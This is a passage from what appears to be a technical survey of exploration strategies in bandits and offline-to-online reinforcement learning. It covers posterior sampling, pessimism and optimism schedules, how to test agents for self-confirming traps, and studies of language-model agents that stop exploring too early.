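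The guarantee does not require a prior. With high probability, the algorithm's regret against the logging policy is at most a small multiple of the bound for LCB, and its regret against the best arm exceeds the bound for UCB by at most a term that grows logarithmically with the horizon. A larger margin shrinks this extra term but weakens the protection against the logging policy. The result covers only bandits, although Sentenac and colleagues expect the idea to extend further.

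Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Design Principles for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the agent shouldn't switch from pessimism to optimism. An arm with little logged data could be good or bad, and no rule for whether to try it is best in both cases. They therefore judge methods by their average performance over the agent's belief, and recommend posterior sampling from the first live step.

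Their argument uses the fact that posterior sampling picks each action with exactly the probability that the action is best. What the agent expects to learn from its own action therefore equals what it would expect to learn from the best one. This gives posterior sampling both the kind of bound that UCB has for live learning and the kind that LCB has for logged data. In environments whose rewards and transitions are linear in a set of known features, its Bayesian regret after N logged and T live steps is at most a constant times

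√(N/C + T) − √(N/C),

where C measures how badly the logs cover the policies that might be optimal. With N/C = 10,000, this factor is 0.5 after 100 live steps and 905 after a million. Without logs it would be 10 and 1,000. Good logs thus prevent most of the early loss and matter little in the long run.

Hu and colleagues also tested a simple gradual switch on a bandit. The agent started with a penalty for uncertainty, as in LCB, and slowly turned it into a bonus, as in UCB. It did badly in every version they tried, whereas posterior sampling matched LCB early on and UCB later.

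The experiment is good evidence against a switch that depends only on elapsed time, but it didn't test one that depends on the data. Its agent changed a single weight for all arms, regardless of what it had observed. This may explain the apparent conflict with Song and colleagues and with Sentenac and colleagues. Song and colleagues also switch gradually, but they raise the level fastest for neglected actions. Sentenac and colleagues say the agent should move toward UCB as the horizon grows, but they let it explore only when its guaranteed earnings can cover the loss.

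The remaining disagreement is about what counts as a loss. Suppose that, according to the logs, one arm gives a reward of 0.6, the agent has a uniform prior for an untested arm, and one round remains. LCB takes the known arm. UCB takes the untested one and loses 0.1 on average. Posterior sampling takes the untested arm with probability 0.4, so its average loss is 0.04. A hospital that must not do worse than current practice has a reason to prefer the budget. Sampling may suit a builder who trusts the prior and cares about average performance over a long run, and it also extends more easily to environments with many states.

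For large problems, Hu and colleagues approximate the posterior with a group of neural networks, using a pessimistic method to train each one on a different random part of the logs. Once live, the agent picks one network's policy at random at each step, favoring those with higher estimated value. They tested this on 21 simulated robot tasks, scored so that random behavior gets 0 and an expert gets 100. Summed over the tasks, scores rose by 698 points within 200,000 live steps, compared with 392 for the next-best method. The regret bound is for exact posterior sampling, so it doesn't apply to this approximation.

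*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) questions whether any one balance between optimism and pessimism can suit every task. The most pessimistic of its trained policies did best when the live task was the same as in the logs, but the most optimistic did best when the gravity, friction and rewards had changed. Its system, HiP3, therefore trains a pool of policies with different balances and uses a bandit algorithm to choose among them at each step based on the current state.

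HiP3 averaged 88.6 on unchanged tasks and 77.3 on changed ones. The next-best method in the main comparison used no logged data and scored 71.9 and 59.4. Three established methods that started from the logs scored lower than that, so a cautious start from logged data can be worse than starting without it. Replacing HiP3's pool of policies with a single policy lowered the average score in all 12 changed settings.

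The evidence supports keeping several balances available, but HiP3 has no regret guarantee for its live phase. Its performance still drops at the start of that phase, and it uses some extra live trials to choose the candidates. The bandit also rates each policy by its immediate reward, so the rating leaves out the value of information that improves later rewards.

### Which method fits which situation

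| Situation | Method | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Few possible environments or independent arms, and a prior the builder trusts | Bayes-adaptive planning, with the Gittins index for independent arms | The agent stops for good if the prior makes further tests look too expensive |
| Table of counts, recoverable mistakes and a reasonable prior | Posterior sampling, with a new draw after any observation that rules out the drawn environment | Long waits if the better environment has a low prior probability |
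| Recoverable mistakes and no prior the builder trusts | Optimism based on observed frequencies, with intervals that widen over time | Many trials of useless actions |
| Early mistakes are expensive but not permanent | The schedule of Song and colleagues, after computing the levels it gives untried actions | Caution may end after one or two pseudo-episodes |
| Separate arms, logged data and a duty not to do worse than current practice | The exploration budget of Sentenac and colleagues | No guarantee for environments with several states |
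| Logged data and a large environment | An ensemble that approximates posterior sampling, or a pool of policies if the live task may differ from the logs | No regret guarantee for the practical versions, and possibly a drop in performance at the start |
| A prior that nobody can inspect, or logs that must support later evaluation | A small rate of random actions, in addition to another method | Distant rewards stay out of reach, and a known danger can be hit by accident |
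| Only a few decisions left | No deliberate exploration | The agent may miss a better action, but has little time to benefit from it |
| Some actions may do permanent damage | Exclude those actions or use an advisor, then apply one of the methods above to the rest | The best policy may need an excluded action |

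## Testing an agent for traps

### The river and the frozen lake

Song and colleagues compared five methods in two small simulated environments. The methods were fixed quantile rules at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, posterior sampling, and their own adaptive schedule, which raises the quantile for neglected actions. Each agent kept a table of counts. Each run lasted 4,500 steps, and the results are averages over 100 runs.

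In RiverSwim, the chain of states described earlier, the large reward is at the right end. Swimming left always works, but swimming right often fails. The level of caution made almost no difference on the ten-state chain, where all three fixed rules stayed near the start and had almost linear regret curves that largely overlapped. It did matter on the six-state chain, where the 0.1 rule had the most regret and the 0.5 rule got close to the right end more often. The adaptive schedule had less regret than posterior sampling on both chains.

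Song and colleagues attribute the traps to the conservatism of the fixed rules, but the 0.5 rule is only mildly cautious. Under a uniform prior over ten next states, the probability that an untried action leads to the right end has a mean of 0.10, a median of 0.074 and a 0.1-quantile of 0.012. An agent can therefore be trapped without being very cautious. Ignoring the value of information is probably part of the cause, but the experiment can't confirm this because it didn't include a Bayes-adaptive planner.

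The adaptive schedule succeeded without raising the quantile level for every action. With its settings on the ten-state chain (δ = 10 and a floor of 0.2), any action that has at least a quarter of the average number of visits stays at the 0.2-quantile for the whole run. If the agent kept repeating one action, the quantile level for an untried action would pass 0.5 after about 300 steps.

FrozenLake tests the opposite risk. The agent crosses a slippery 4 × 4 grid with four holes to reach a goal that gives a reward of 1. It moves in its chosen direction only half the time and otherwise slips sideways. Song and colleagues added a shortcut that drops the agent into a hole with probability θ and otherwise two squares from the goal. They set θ to 0.7 or 0.9. The agent can leave a hole, but each attempt succeeds with probability 0.2, so getting out takes five steps on average.

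Caution helped here. All the fixed rules had less regret than posterior sampling, which can draw an environment where the shortcut looks safe and then take the shortcut. The 0.3 rule generally did better than the 0.5 rule, but the 0.1 rule could do worse than the 0.3 rule. The adaptive schedule again had less regret than posterior sampling.

These simulations show that the best level of caution depends on the environment. They can't show how often real tasks contain self-confirming traps, because Song and colleagues chose one environment where timid agents do badly and another where bold agents do badly. The researchers also set δ to 5 for the shorter river and 10 for the other environments, while the fixed rules had preset levels. This choice may not matter much, since final regret on FrozenLake without the shortcut was 297 at δ = 5, 291 at δ = 10 and 288 at δ = 15.

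Averaging over runs can also hide traps. A mean reward of half the maximum could come from 100 mediocre runs, or from 50 excellent runs and 50 stuck in a trap. Anyone testing an agent for traps should therefore look at individual runs.

### Planting a better option

A test needs an environment where the tester knows a better option exists. The five-state environment is a convenient place to start because the correct choice is already known for each planner and prior, so a program that chooses differently has a bug. The tester can then move to a simulator of the real task and make one rarely used action better by a known amount.

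Each test also needs a control in which the familiar action really is best. Without one, an agent that experiments endlessly would pass. In the five-state environment, the control is the bad kernel.

The tester next varies the prior and the level of caution together, since either can cause the trap. For an agent with a table of counts, the tester can add imaginary failures to the row of the better action and count how many it takes to stop the agent from trying that action. A language model has no quantile to adjust, and its sampling temperature is a poor substitute. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) found that a higher temperature mainly changed how the model's behavior looked, while the underlying strategy stayed rigid.

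For each setting, the tester counts the runs in which the agent never returns to the best action. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) calls this a **suffix failure** at step t, meaning that the agent never takes the best action from step t to the end of the run. *DORA Explorer* (2026) counts these failures from the halfway point. This definition suits bandits, but in environments with several states the tester should instead count the runs in which the agent's final policy is still suboptimal. Otherwise, an agent that probes once, commits and collects 1 per step forever could be counted as a failure because it never probes again.

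This count can reveal failures that average regret doesn't show. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on bandit problems, using either imitation of a standard exploration algorithm or reinforcement learning. The trained models had about as little regret as UCB and Thompson sampling. But they were more likely than the untrained models to abandon the best arm early and never return, because they had mostly learned a more skillful form of greedy action selection.

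Detecting rare traps takes many runs. In the earlier two-arm example, the greedy agent gets stuck about 1% of the time, so 100 runs have a 37% chance of containing no failure. A tester needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. Twenty runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

Visit counts help explain the failures. A common summary is the share of steps that went to the least-used action, multiplied by the number of actions, so that even use scores 1. A good agent also stops using bad actions, so a score near 0 is a problem only if the agent knew too little about the action when it stopped. In the two-arm example with a known reward of 0.3, an agent that quits the unknown arm after two failures still gives it a 34% chance of being better. After 20 failures, that chance is about 0.06%. Both agents may go 1,000 rounds without trying the arm again and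 so score near 0, but only the first quit while the arm still had a serious chance of being better.

The tester can also calculate how much of the lost reward comes from missing information. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) does this by calculating the reward an ideal planner could have earned from the information the agent gathered. In the five-state environment under the good kernel, the trapped agent has seen only the safe action, which is worth 5, and it earns all of that. The entire shortfall of 3.1 therefore comes from failing to explore.

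### What to measure when the truth is unknown

Outside a test, neither the agent nor its operator can calculate regret, because that requires knowing the value of the best policy in the true environment. They can't work out that value from the agent's log, because the log can be the same with and without a trap, as in the five-state environment.

Steady rewards and accurate predictions are not evidence of success either. The trapped agent perfectly predicts the results of its own actions. It also earns exactly 0.5 at every step, while an agent that escapes earns nothing for two steps before its reward rises.

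An operator can instead calculate the **plausible gap**, which is the most that the agent could gain by changing its policy in any environment it still considers plausible:

gap = max over plausible P of [V\*_P(s) − V^π_P(s)].

Here V\*_P is the best achievable value in environment P, and V^π_P is the value of the agent's current policy there. In the five-state environment, the gap between them is 8.1 − 5 = 3.1 as long as the agent stays in s₀, and it drops to zero once the agent has probed and acted on the result.

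With a table of counts, the operator can draw environments from the posterior, solve each one and compare its best policy with the current one. The operator should take a high percentile of the results rather than the maximum, which keeps rising with the number of draws. Song and colleagues already do part of this in FrozenLake, where every 200 steps they evaluate the current policy in 147 environments drawn from the posterior and report the 0.1-quantile. That figure measures robustness, and a trapped agent can score well on it. At μ = 0.8 in the five-state environment, for example, staying scores 5, while probing and then committing scores 0. To find traps, the operator would also need to calculate the best value in each sampled environment.

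The gap depends on the agent's own belief, so this test can miss a trap caused by a bad prior. If the true environment has a posterior probability of 0.1%, a sample of 147 draws has an 86% chance of not including it. The operator can check for such a trap by repeating the calculation with a less confident prior.

A large gap is normal early in learning, so the operator also needs to know whether observations are still changing the agent's choices. The program can record the time since the last such change. After each update, it compares the new plan with the old one in the states the agent visits. For an agent that randomizes, it compares the probabilities of the actions. If there has been no change for a long time, a small gap suggests that the agent has finished learning, while a large gap is the warning sign of a trap.

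Even then, the familiar action may be the best one. The operator can check with a **limited trial** of the neglected action, after ruling out permanent damage and setting the number of tries in advance. The trial has to be long enough to show what the action makes possible. In the five-state environment, probing earns nothing by itself, so judging the trial by its immediate reward would wrongly favor staying. The operator should instead look at how the trial changes the agent's belief, and then let the agent replan.

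### A trial with numbers

The earlier agent with a table of counts has tried the familiar action 1,000 times, with 300 successes, and still has a uniform prior for the other action. Its reward is steady at about 0.30 per try, and no observation has ever changed its choice.

The agent keeps choosing the familiar action because it compares 0.1-quantiles, which are 0.28 for that action and 0.10 for the untried one. But under the agent's own beliefs, the untried action has a 70% chance of being better. If "plausible" means up to the 0.9-quantile, the untried action could succeed 90% of the time, and the plausible gap is 0.60 per try.

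The operator has the agent try the neglected action 20 times. If the action never succeeds, the agent loses about 6 units of reward. The table shows three possible results, calculated from the updated counts.

| Successes in 20 tries | 0.1-quantile | 0.9-quantile | Remaining gap per try | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.42 before switching | The agent switches, even under its cautious rule |
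| 6 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.15 | The agent stays, and the question remains open |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.29 | None | The agent stays, with good reason |

The agent switches if at least 9 of the 20 tries succeed. If the action's true success rate is 0.6, this happens 94% of the time. With five tries, the agent would need at least three successes, and the chance of that is 68%. The longer trial is well worth running if many decisions remain, because switching gains 0.3 per try, or 300 over the next 1,000 tries.

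With 6 successes, a longer trial could settle the question, but the most the agent can plausibly gain has dropped from 0.60 to 0.15 per try. The operator can weigh that gain against the downsides of more tries, taking into account the number of decisions left.

### Language-model agents that stop exploring

Language models have no explicit posterior to inspect, so a tester usually can't prove that one is in a self-confirming trap, but can still test for one by planting options and counting choices. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model repeatedly delegate arithmetic questions to one of two peers, which answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time. Before each choice, the model saw how often it had asked each peer and how often that peer had been right. The prompt also reminded it that a peer with few attempts might be underexplored.

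The experiment tested Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 in 30 runs of 50 rounds each. All three often chose one peer within the first few rounds and then used it almost exclusively. In many runs, that peer was the worse one. GPT-5 explored more than the other two but still often settled too early. These are older models, so the results don't show how current ones would behave.

In a further experiment, Choi and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B different kinds of help to look for the cause of lock-in. The two peers had success rates of 60% and 40%, and they counted a run as locked in if the model chose the worse peer in most of the last ten rounds.

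| Help given to the model | Runs locked in to the worse peer | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| The usual prompt | 50.0% | 20.0 |
| The UCB formula | 23.3% | 13.5 |
| UCB scores from a calculator | 0% | 9.9 |
| None, because UCB chose directly | 0% | 9.8 |

The model could follow an exploration rule when a calculator did the arithmetic, but not when it had only the formula. The lock-in rate alone is a weak measure, because a random selector would score 38%. The evidence for lock-in comes from the main experiment, where most runs used one peer almost all the time or almost never. Counting suffix failures from the halfway point would better distinguish lock-in from random choice, because a random selector would almost never avoid the better peer for 25 rounds.

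A model's own explanation is not a reliable sign that it explores well. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their traces. But how strongly they stated that intention did not correlate with two of three measures of how new or unusual their choices were, and correlated only weakly with the third. When the models had a tool that estimated uncertainty, all three correlations were positive.

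*Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) found agents that had nearly stopped exploring for a different reason. The study simulated a laboratory search for good protein variants. The agent has 60 noisy measurements and 160,000 candidates, of which only 7% work at all. It can use each measurement to test a new candidate or repeat an old one, and at the end it names the candidate it considers best. The simulation uses data from real proteins with scrambled names and an artificial set of candidates, so the true values are known.

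On the protein GB1, where the best candidate has a value of 8.76, 92% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's measurements and 96% of DeepSeek V3.1's were repeats. They tested an average of only 3.9 and 2.4 different candidates, respectively, and their final choices had values of 1.12 and 0.84. A scripted rule that tried small changes to its best candidate reached 6.09. GPT-6.1 Sol, the newest of the five models, repeated only 19% of its measurements and reached 6.36, about the same as the script.

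Noise explains only part of the repetition. On the artificial candidates, Karim and Keon also made every measurement exact, so repeating one gave no new information. The three models that repeated most, including Opus 4.7, still used between half and nearly all of their measurements on repeats. They chose almost perfectly among the candidates they had tested, so their final answers looked reasonable, but they fell short because they never measured better candidates.

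Karim and Keon then tested possible causes. Giving the models a summary of past measurements or a description of how the candidates' values were related changed the share of repeats by at most five percentage points. Giving them a list of ten untried candidates cut repeats sharply. On GB1, the list also raised the value of the final choices of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 by more than three units. These models would still explore but had run out of candidates they judged worth trying. Neither caution nor a bad estimate of the value of information fully describes that failure, and a tester who measured only the final reward would have missed it.
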